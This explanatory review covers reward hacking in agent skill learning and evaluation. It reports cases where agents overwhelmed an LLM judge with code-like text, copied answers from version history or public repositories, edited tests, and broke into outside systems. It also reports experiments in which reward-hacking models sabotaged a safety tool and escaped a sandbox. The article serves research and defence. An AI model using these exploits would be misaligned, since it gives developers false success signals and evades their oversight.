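# Reward hacking and misleading success signals in the evaluation of agent skill learning

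## What is a learned skill, and what tells an agent it succeeded?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, together with the program that runs it. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that use what they learn from one task in later ones. These agents often store what they learn as skills, which are reusable procedures, written in text or code, that are kept outside the model's weights, where a person can open and edit them. To learn from a run, an agent needs a success signal, which is a judgment of whether the run succeeded. This signal may come from software tests, a list of criteria or a second language model acting as judge, and each of these sources is sometimes wrong. An agent may also learn to get a good verdict without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

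The harness is the program around the model. It holds the prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score always measures the model and harness together. The evaluation set-up is the separate part of a benchmark that hands out tasks and grades them. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's actions, observations and final output. It can contain false claims, such as an agent's final message that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

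Suppose an agent practises on spreadsheet tasks, each of which gives it a workbook of spending records and asks for a total per department. After a few dozen runs, it writes itself a checklist: read the header row before editing, enter the totals as formulas, and recalculate the workbook and reread the values before saving. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather skills over a series of tasks, reproduces a real run that shows why the last step is useful. The agent in that run worked out that a file can contain a formula without its computed value, so a program reading the values finds blanks.

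The checklist is a skill, and the collection the agent later retrieves it from is a skill library. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 65 papers, defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies (here, a workbook that needs totals), the policy π is the procedure, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface an agent uses to call the skill, including its name, its inputs and what it returns. A tool, by contrast, is a single call with no decisions inside it, like a function that opens a workbook. A plan usually lasts for one session, and a memory of an earlier run is a record of what happened, not instructions for how to act.

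In practice, "skill" has a looser meaning than the formula suggests. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) found six things under the name: programs, short written lessons, folders that combine text and code, small trained additions to a model's weights, stored trajectories, and mere labels for what an agent can do. A skill's form limits how it can be checked. A program can be run against tests, but a written lesson such as the checklist can be judged only indirectly, through the tasks an agent does with it.

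### From Minecraft programs to folders

Histories of agent skill learning usually start with *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), in which the language model GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small programs. One component proposed a task, and GPT-4 wrote a program for it, then revised the program using the game's responses and error messages. A second instance of GPT-4 used the player's state to judge whether the program had achieved the task, and suggested a correction if it had not. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task. It stored programs that passed in a library, indexed by numerical encodings of their descriptions, and retrieved the five closest matches for each new task.

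Voyager found 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as competing agents. Removing the second GPT-4 instance cut the number of items by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback. The library mostly made Voyager faster. In a fresh world, Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts at four unfamiliar tasks, and the version without a library succeeded in eleven. Averaged over three runs, a golden sword took 18 rounds with the library and 30 without it.

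Li classifies Voyager as a system that verifies by executing tests. This overstates the rigour of its check, because programs entered the library based on GPT-4's reading of the game state, which was sometimes wrong. Wang and colleagues report that the model could fail to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the player had beaten a spider.

Later systems applied skills to websites and software repositories, and skills began to mix prose with code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the format that many of the 2026 papers use, a folder with a file named SKILL.md. When the agent starts, it sees only each skill's name and description. It reads the rest of the file if the task seems to need it, and opens further documents or runs bundled scripts as needed. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025.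 Anthropic also advises users to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes as a skill, which is how the spreadsheet checklist was produced.

This literature is very new. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, which covers papers through the end of May 2026, two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from 2026. Much of the evidence comes from preprints that nobody has yet replicated.

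### The life of a checklist

Li writes a change to a library as L(t+1) = T(L(t), τ, r). The new library depends on the old one, a trigger τ (such as the end of a task), and a learning signal r (such as a score or a written critique). Surveys divide this process into seven or eight stages, and the checklist goes through most of them.

The agent's initial evidence is a set of trajectories that the success signal has already marked as successes or failures. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* that a successful run can contain pointless steps and a failed run can contain a good decision, which is a reason to compare many runs before drawing a lesson from any of them. The agent then uses the comparison to draft a proposal, the three-line checklist. To check the draft, the agent tries it on some tasks or a judging model reads it.

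Admission is the decision to let the draft into the library. Li calls the line between candidates and admitted skills the most important boundary in the process, because a language model can produce plausible procedures very easily. A system that admits every candidate only accumulates notes. The decision need not be final. Some systems admit a skill on trial or hold it in quarantine, and one system, PSN, reverses a change to its skills if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

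Once admitted, the checklist helps only if the agent finds it. Li cites a controlled study in which performance fell sharply once a library grew past roughly 64 to 128 skills, as near-duplicates crowded the search. Ding and colleagues report a test with about 80,000 skills in which choosing by name and description alone lowered accuracy by 31 to 44%, compared with searching the full text. Agents using the folder format make their first choice from those two fields alone, though most users' libraries are presumably far smaller than the one tested.

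Then the office changes its template and the header moves to row three. The agent, or a maintenance routine, repairs the checklist. If the checklist still performs poorly, it should be retired, meaning removed from the skill library. To do this well, the system needs a record of which runs and verdicts justified adding the skill. Counting how often the agent opens the checklist is not enough because, as Li notes from work on SkillFlow, frequent use does not imply usefulness. Retirement matters because a skill can make an agent perform worse. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark, SkillsBench, on which skills that agents wrote for themselves slightly lowered the average pass rate.

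### What can do the judging

A verifier is the mechanism that produces the success signal. The simplest kind is a deterministic test, which is fixed code that gives the same verdict on the same input. For the spreadsheet task, it might compare twelve cells with twelve expected numbers. Such tests are fast, take little compute, and can be repeated by anyone, but they can reject correct work in an unexpected form. Anthropic describes a test in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, that rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991 followed by further digits. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark. It scored 95% after repairs to the grading and tasks and a move to a less restrictive harness, so rigid tests explain only part of the gap. Deterministic tests can also accept incorrect work when the error is in something they don't check, such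 as a thirteenth cell in the spreadsheet.

A final-state check inspects what the agent leaves behind, such as a file on disk or a row in a database, and ignores what the agent claims. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of web pages, counts a setting only after the agent commits it, by pressing Save or Apply where the page requires that. It also keeps the target values out of everything the agent can read, across 2,910 pages. A final-state check can still miss errors that its condition doesn't cover. An agent working on a spreadsheet could pass by producing the right totals, even if it overwrote the source records on another sheet or typed the totals in as fixed numbers that won't update when the data changes.

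Even the final state of a spreadsheet can be hard to read correctly. Excel and LibreOffice, an open-source office suite, can evaluate the same formula differently, and some software writes formulas without computing them. The system in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) therefore recalculates each saved workbook in LibreOffice, reads the values back by a separate method and has a second model compare them with the task. It allows at most two rounds of this.

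When no fixed test fits, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the work is good. If the judge has a reference answer, it compares the agent's workbook with that answer and can accept a different layout. Any error in the reference carries over to the judgment, and the judge may mark down a valid solution that the reference's author did not think of.

A reference-free judge has to work out the correct result itself. The spreadsheet-grading prompt in *DUET* (2026) instructs the judge to derive its criteria from the request and the original workbook before looking at the output, compute the expected answer where it can, and then compare output and input cell by cell. A judge in *Verify by Doing* (2026) did something similar for a task that involved finding research awards whose spending was out of step with their duration, for instance those with at most 25% of the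 time gone and more than 50% of the money spent. The judge wrote a program that recomputed the list from the source data and checked whether two candidate workbooks contained exactly those awards.

This is much stronger than asking a model for its impression, but the program follows the judge's interpretation of the task. For example, it skips any award without a start or end date. An agent that also skipped those awards would pass on that point, even if the user wanted them included.

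A rubric breaks the verdict into explicit criteria, usually for a judging model to apply. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives its judge one criterion, which the judge decides from the wording of the agent's final response if that is enough. Otherwise it inspects the files, runs code to test computed values, and cites the evidence for each finding. A rubric misses anything its criteria don't cover, and vague criteria produce inconsistent verdicts. Li adds that a judge's standards can drift and that agents can learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric. Anthropic recommends calibrating such judges against human experts and letting them answer "Unknown". Human graders remain the standard of comparison, but they are too slow and expensive to mark every practice run.

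### One signal, four jobs

A developer who has built a verifier will want to reuse it. The same verifier can supply the training reward, determine which skills are added to or removed from the library, and produce the score reported in the paper.

Suppose the verifier for the spreadsheet task checks only whether every total cell contains a number. Training then no longer favours correct sums over quick ones. A checklist with the line "put 0 in any total you cannot compute" passes the admission check. It keeps passing afterwards, so no retirement rule removes it, and the reported score rises. A more careful checklist, which tells the agent to leave such a total blank and flag the missing records, fails repeatedly and is removed. The loop doesn't expose the error because every verdict in it comes from the same faulty check.

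Voyager was better protected than this, perhaps by accident. It kept GPT-4's weights fixed and never removed a skill from its library. Its main result counted items obtained in the game, so a wrong verdict from the judging model could admit a bad program to the library but could not add an item to the count.

Many later systems combine the jobs. Ding and colleagues observe that methods based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) tend to use the reward for the whole task, so it is unclear whether a gain came from better skills or a better model. One system they describe, D2Skill, runs each task with and without the retrieved skills and learns from the difference in success rate. This separates the effect of the skills from that of the model, but a flaw in the verifier still directly affects the difference. Ding and colleagues also list verifier reliability among the details that benchmark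 papers leave out.

### Reward hacking and what resembles it

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a problem that people had long known from examples, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses and ignored the race. Their definition compares policies, that is, rules for choosing actions. Let J_true(π) be the reward that policy π earns on average by the standard people care about, and J_proxy(π) what it earns by the standard they measure. The two standards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

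J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the measured score but lowers true performance. For example, the pair meets the definition if actually summing the values gets eight out of ten workbooks right and passes eight checks, while filling in zeros gets none right and passes all ten.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the measured reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the two rooms twice as highly. If the measured reward counts the attic and the bedroom, there is no reversal, even though the kitchen is still missing. Leaving something out of the measured reward is sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

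A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the reward function sets the weights. When an agent can shift those frequencies a little in every direction, some shift will be an improvement under one reward function but not under another, unless one of them rates all policies equally or both rank them identically. With a finite set of policies, harmless proxies do exist, though the theorem that proves this doesn't show how to find one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates that theorem with a corrected condition. For skills, choosing between two fixed checklists is a finite problem, while training a model's weights is close to the continuous case.

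Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, since it depends only on whether a reversal is possible. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires that the proxy correlate with true reward under a base policy, and defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves true reward lower than under that policy. In its traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, yet the policy optimised for speed does worse than typical human drivers. In everyday use, "reward hacking" is broader than either definition and covers any way of raising the measured score without accomplishing the intended task.

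Three other problems also make a score misleading, and they call for different remedies.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Spreadsheet example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent raises its score by a route that does not do the task | The check reads only the grand total, so the agent types a number there and leaves the department rows empty |
| Honest verifier error | The agent attempts the task as intended and the verdict is wrong | The formulas are right, but the check reads stored values and finds blanks |
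| Skill overfitting | A skill's gain on practice tasks shrinks or vanishes on new ones | The checklist says that amounts are in column H, which holds only for the practice workbooks |
| Contamination | The model saw the test answers in training | The model reproduces totals from a published solution without adding anything up |

A false pass, meaning a wrong verdict in the agent's favour, can begin as an accidental verifier error and become reward hacking once training or selection starts to favour the behaviour that produced it. Overfitting can occur even when every verdict is correct, because the checklist does work on the practice workbooks. Experiments on new tasks have measured how much of the gain carries over. Contamination differs from leaks during a run because it happens before the run begins, so the trajectory can look clean. In one example of a leak, Anthropic discovered that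 Claude had gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left over from earlier trials.

Real failures do not always fit one row. In one spreadsheet task in SkillFlow, the verifier crashed because the conversion program it called did not recognise the option "--recalculate". Besides this apparent verifier error, SkillFlow's own diagnosis of the run lists a missing recalculation and missing or incomplete checking, so a repaired verifier might still have failed the workbook.

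## How do agents learn to exploit a faulty success signal?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at its tasks, a verifier scores them, and training changes the weights to make the kinds of attempt that score better more likely. A model can learn to exploit the verifier this way even if it understands nothing about it. The model first has to try an exploit, perhaps by chance, because training can reinforce only what the model has done, and the verifier has to credit the attempt. The exploit then becomes more common if the verifier credits it more often than honest work.

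### How a shortcut spreads

Suppose an agent has two ways of handling the spreadsheet task. When it works honestly, it adds up the records and passes 40% of the time, and every one of those passes is a true success. When it uses the exploit, it types in plausible numbers without adding anything up. The faulty check passes 90% of these attempts, and none of them truly succeeds. If the exploit makes up a share s of all attempts, then

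measured score = 0.4(1 − s) + 0.9s

true score = 0.4(1 − s)

| Exploit's share of attempts | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.405 | 0.396 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.895 | 0.004 |

When the agent uses the exploit in 1% of attempts, it raises the measured score by half a percentage point, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations in training. At 99%, the measured score has more than doubled, but the agent does the task correctly in only 4 out of 1,000 attempts.

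In a simple form of training, the developer keeps the attempts that passed in each round and trains the agent to reproduce that mixture. Of the first 1,000 attempts, 990 are honest and yield 396 passes, while 10 use the exploit and yield 9. The exploit therefore makes up 1% of the attempts but 2.2% of the training data. Every round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so the exploit reaches 57% of attempts after six rounds and 99% after twelve. Practical training methods change the agent in smaller and noisier steps, but on average they also increase the exploit's share. If none of the first 1,000 attempts had used the exploit, its share would have stayed at zero.

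The exploit's advantage depends on how hard it is to pass honestly. On easy workbooks, where honest attempts pass 95% of the time, the agent would slowly stop using the same exploit. The advantage is largest on tasks the agent cannot yet do, which are also the tasks where it has the most left to learn.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning amplified hacking that models had already learned during earlier fine-tuning. It also cites a case where the exploit was simpler than the task. Models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether the answer gave each example its correct label. After training, the models often listed the labels one by one instead of giving a rule.

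### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues analyse mathematically how false passes grow in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model using automated checks, such as comparing a response with a known answer or running a test suite. They hold the verifier fixed and assume it accepts every correct response, so its only errors are false passes. They call every false pass a hack, however it came about.

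Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). Training raises p and takes no account of q. Over time, the probability of a correct response changes at the rate

(1 − q)(dp/dt) − p(dq/dt).

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. The second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted responses are wrong. Over some stretch of training, reward rises while correctness falls if and only if the loss outweighs the gain at some moment:

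p(dq/dt) > (1 − q)(dp/dt).

In the spreadsheet example, this holds throughout because the honest attempts never improve. As the exploit's share goes from 1% to 50% to 99%, q goes from 2% to 69% to nearly 100%. In real training, honest attempts often improve too, so the share of false passes can grow while the agent makes real progress. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 70%, which raises the reward by the same amount whatever happens to q. If q rises from 10% to 20%, correct responses still increase, from 45% to 56%. If q rises from 10% to 40%, they fall to 42%.

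Moya and colleagues also work out when q grows at all. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a small change to the weights most increases the (log) probability of correct responses, false passes and rejected responses respectively. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The term containing q, called hack bias, is never negative. False passes contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. The other term, leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when the change that makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones makes false passes more likely still. In the spreadsheet task, this could happen if the agent learned never to leave a total cell empty. Correct workbooks have no empty totals and many rejected ones do, but the easiest way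 to fill a cell is to type any number.

An exploit can therefore become more common relative to honest work without having a higher pass rate. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues give, a model chooses among one correct response, one false pass and one rejected response, and the verifier rewards the first two equally. The false pass becomes more common relative to the correct response whenever it is already the more common of the two. In their simulations, when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness improved along with reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

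This analysis assumes an idealised learner that follows the exact gradient in continuous time. The condition for q to grow applies only at the current weights, so q may grow at one point in training but not later.

### What the training record can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no search of the training record is guaranteed to find the false passes. The record contains the prompts, the responses, the verdicts, the model's weights and anything computed from these.

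A monitor that uses only the training record may be unable to distinguish a run in which every accepted response is correct from one in which some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both runs, the model receives the same rewards, makes the same updates and produces the same responses, so the two records are identical.

Even when a run is known to contain false passes, the record is not enough to determine which responses they are. An automatic correction based on the record therefore cannot guarantee fewer false passes without also losing correct responses. The same record could have come from a run in which the correct responses and the false passes were swapped, and the correction would do harm in that run.

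These proofs do not rule out monitors that use knowledge of the task. More verdicts from the same verifier would not help identify false passes, but someone who knows that a department with recorded spending cannot have a total of zero can catch some of them by reading the trajectories.

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose auditing accepted responses to find out whether they are correct. Their method makes the false passes found by audit less likely, and it removes any part of this adjustment that would change how fast overall acceptance is rising. Probability therefore moves from false passes to correct responses. The mathematical guarantee requires audits that cover every false pass the model produces and a correction strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward.

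They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning but the right last two digits, so copying it earned a false pass. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter.

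The model had already practised copying the hint before this training began, because 30% of its earlier demonstrations were false passes. The experiment therefore tests how an exploit grows, but not how a model finds one. The audits were also always right, whereas human reviewers of long agent trajectories would sometimes be wrong.

### Overwhelming a judging model

Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta that tests agents on a simulated phone with email, calendar, messaging and other apps. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of correct actions prepared by human annotators. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. An LLM judge decides whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent to the reference.

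Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, used an early version of this verifier as a training reward, and the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. In one such task, the agent has to find the city where most of the user's friends live. Only the final message to the user counts, so the verdict depended almost entirely on how the judge read that message. As training went on, the agent filled these messages with strings that resembled increasingly complex code. The strings overwhelmed the judge, which passed messages that contained no meaningful information.

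Froger and colleagues had the judging model make another check, on the style of the message, which was the same for every task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments, but they give no rates. A style check suits this exploit because an answer about friends and cities should not look like code. It would not catch a short, well-written wrong answer, so the comparison with the reference is still needed.

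They also test the verifier. They alter a correct solution in ways that should either keep it correct or make it wrong, then check that the verdict matches. For instance, a reply to the wrong email should turn a pass into a fail, while a harmless rewording should not. These tests are quick to run after every change to the verifier. As Froger and colleagues point out, altered solutions may not resemble what agents really do, and the tests catch only the errors that somebody thought of. Nobody would have thought to test for messages full of code, for example, before the agent produced them.

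For this reason, they also labelled 450 real trajectories by hand. The verifier passed 95% of the true successes, and 99% of the trajectories it passed were true successes. When they instead gave the same judging model all the actions and criteria in a single prompt and asked for a verdict, only 53% of the trajectories it passed were true successes. The verifier did better because it used exact checks wherever possible and left only free text to the judge. The trajectories came from agents running various models on the benchmark, and an agent trained to raise this verifier's score would be a harder test.

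### Learning to satisfy a rubric

A judge that applies a rubric makes many small decisions about each answer, and a model can learn to exploit errors in any of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier judged the answer to meet.

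In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training.

To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers every 25 training steps. They identified the criteria that the training verifier credited now but not at the previous comparison, then calculated the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. The measure is cautious because one panel member's acceptance is enough to keep a criterion from counting as rejected.

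| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
| Newly credited medical criteria that the panel rejects | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited science criteria that the panel rejects | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 83% agreement was measured on answers that had not been optimised against the verifier, so it does not show that the verifier is good enough for training. During training, the model moved towards answers that the verifier overrated. The reward from the weak verifier kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained on medical questions with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter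 of its gain by step 450, while its counterpart with the strong verifier improved to the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern under the weak verifier.

The strong verifier gave wrongful credit about a seventh as many times as the other verifier, but its errors were of the same kinds. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related or merely on-topic statement in place of the specific one required. These proportions barely differed between the two verifiers or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from one model's blind spots. A stronger verifier reduces the number of errors an agent can exploit but does not eliminate them.

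Even a rubric applied without error can reward the wrong thing. In the medical run with the strong verifier, panel judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

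A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The strong verifier still helped, since overall quality fell less than half as much as it did under the weak one in both subjects.

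Consulting a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the measure tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, around when the panel's score peaked, although the reward was still rising. These four runs do not establish a guarantee, which Moya and colleagues' proofs rule out, but the proofs still allow a useful correlation of this kind.

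The panel is made of language models and may share some errors with the verifiers it checks. It agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another on comparable material. Each combination of verifier and subject had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Answers left in the environment

Some exploits produce work that would pass any test of the result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on a mixture of programming, terminal and office tasks. In one programming environment, CodeWorld, the agent had to add a feature to an existing software project. It found working versions of the missing code elsewhere on the machine, among build products, installed packages and spare copies of the source, and copied them into place. On bug-fixing tasks, it recovered the official fix from the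 project's version history.

In one early run, the agent recovered an answer in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. These figures imply that a trajectory with a recovered answer was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without. In the spreadsheet example, the exploit passed only 2.25 times as often as honest work. CodeWorld was also very hard. Another Qwen model failed all eight attempts on more than four-fifths of the tasks in an initial screening, so honest attempts were unlikely to earn a reward.

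The code did work, so the test results were accurate. A stricter check of the final state would not have helped, because the problem was how the agent had obtained the code. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the environment, removing build products, installed copies of the projects, parallel source folders and the version history that exposed fixes. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals, so that an agent's edits to a test could not affect its score. These changes address the leaks they had identified. They had also seen agents recover answers this way in evaluation runs on two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench, where a recovered answer directly raises the reported score.

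A different problem arose in office tasks, where an LLM judge contributed to the reward. The judge was too lenient about malformed tool calls, which the system could not read and therefore rejected. At training step 93, one trajectory received full reward although the system had rejected 90 calls over its 144 turns. Malformed calls earned credit because they appeared in trajectories that the judge rewarded. Two steps later, rejected calls occurred in all 256 office trajectories used for training, and in 94% of their turns. The agent could no longer operate its tools reliably, and its reward collapsed.

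Zhang and colleagues then required evidence from actual tool output before giving credit for an action, went back to an earlier copy of the model, and deducted 0.1 from the reward for every malformed call. Performance degraded again at step 146. They cut the number of turns allowed from 150 to 50 and halved the length of the agent's responses, but the reward collapsed again at step 187. Finally, they ended an attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call, and training stayed stable until step 270. Because each repair was added to the earlier ones, it is unclear whether the last rule alone would have been enough.

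### What else a model learns

The exploits described so far affect the tasks on which the model learned them. Anthropic has run two experiments on whether training that rewards exploiting loopholes also changes a model's behaviour in other situations. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to show other kinds it wasn't trained to show.

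The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Because the model had these hints, the experiment does not measure how readily a model would find the loopholes without them. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to comply with safety rules, although nobody had trained or told it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

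Anthropic then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards the responses people prefer. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes, and the model learned to exploit them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. Anthropic had designed the study to provoke and examine such behaviour under controlled conditions, and Exame cautions against concluding that agents in ordinary use are looking for ways around their tasks.

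Because blocking every loophole is difficult, Anthropic used the 2025 experiment to test a way of limiting the damage. It gave the model training instructions that presented reward hacking as allowed, which The Decoder calls inoculation prompts. Models trained with these prompts showed much less misalignment, while strict warnings against hacking led to more. The proposed explanation is that a model that learns to cheat when cheating is forbidden also learns to associate it with deception and sabotage, and that permission breaks this association. Anthropic uses the prompts when training its Claude models to limit the harm from undetected hacks, but they do not repair the verifier or stop the hacking.

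Permission to reward hack may not work when a model learns it from training documents. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, in an environment with two loopholes: ending the program before the tests could run, and returning the expected outputs without solving the problem. The documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

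## How often do agents take shortcuts, and how should such runs be scored?

Training can make a shortcut common, but a developer can't infer from that alone how often finished agents take one. Published rates range from under 1% to more than 95%, depending on which tasks the researchers chose, how they selected the runs and what they counted as a shortcut.

### Shortcuts in 456 public runs

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, studied agent runs from three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 3 (command-line tasks), SkillsBench, and ClawsBench (simulated workplace software). They selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, all with complete records, including the task files, the agent's actions and the verifier's output. One person proposed a label for each run, three annotators reviewed it independently, and the team settled any disagreements.

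The annotators found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 trajectories, or 69%. They divided these into 419 episodes, and 80 trajectories contained more than one. An episode is a single route to a higher score, so the annotators counted repeated attempts at the same exploit once. They also counted failed attempts, and in roughly a fifth of the episodes the agent tried to exploit a feature of its workspace that had no effect on the verifier.

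The corpus is better evidence of how exploits work and when they happen than of how common they are, so the 69% is not a general rate of reward hacking. Terminal-Bench 3 supplied 383 of the trajectories, from checks that its maintainers had published. SkillsBench supplied 55 out of 23,648 available runs, and 48 of those 55 contained reward hacking. If the 55 were typical, agents hacked most SkillsBench runs, but if none of the other runs contained hacking, the rate was 0.2%. The corpus also mixes natural exploits with deliberately elicited ones, and 178 of its 189 task versions have at least one exploit.

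Zheng and colleagues found that the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents often looked for weaknesses early, but they usually did legitimate work before exploiting anything. Someone who read only the first half of a typical hacked run would therefore miss the exploit. Agents can also explore systems outside the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

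Checks before and after a run can also miss shortcuts that are visible only in what the agent did during the run. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that matched the records. Another found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both received full reward. A check before the run would find the same weakness in both cases, because the answers were accessible over the network. A check of the final file would find nothing wrong with the copied answers, which passed all ten tests.

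Zheng and colleagues therefore built a system that records a run from the evaluation side, including what the verifier received and where the score came from. They tested it on 144 cases: honest runs on safe tasks, honest runs on exploitable tasks, and replays of known exploits. The system gave a verdict in 126 cases and was right in 121, and it cleared none of the exploits. A language model given only the task, the trajectory and the outcome was right 36% of the time. The cases were harder than average because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where the task files alone could not settle whether the agent was at fault.

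They also worked out which exploits a developer could have prevented by isolating parts of the evaluation set-up. Running the verifier in a separate environment would have prevented the exploit in 82 to 95% of the tasks affected by four kinds of weakness, such as answers the agent could read and test files it could edit. None of the isolation methods helped where the set-up treated a crash as a pass, or where the success criterion was too weak.

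### A benchmark that plants the shortcut

Researchers can also create an opportunity to cheat and count how many agents take it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety released in September, does this across ten categories, including mathematical research, software engineering and board games. In one environment, the agent competes in a tournament to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. The benchmark counts trying to read the file as cheating, but not just noticing the pointer.

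The prompt never tells the agent to leave the file alone. Most of the benchmark relies on unstated expectations like this, but three environments explicitly forbid the agent to compute with code. In these, the agent counts jigsaw pieces, factors a large number, or finds numbers that add up to a target. One category has no planted file and measures sycophancy, meaning how far an agent's probability estimates shift towards the user's opinions or interests.

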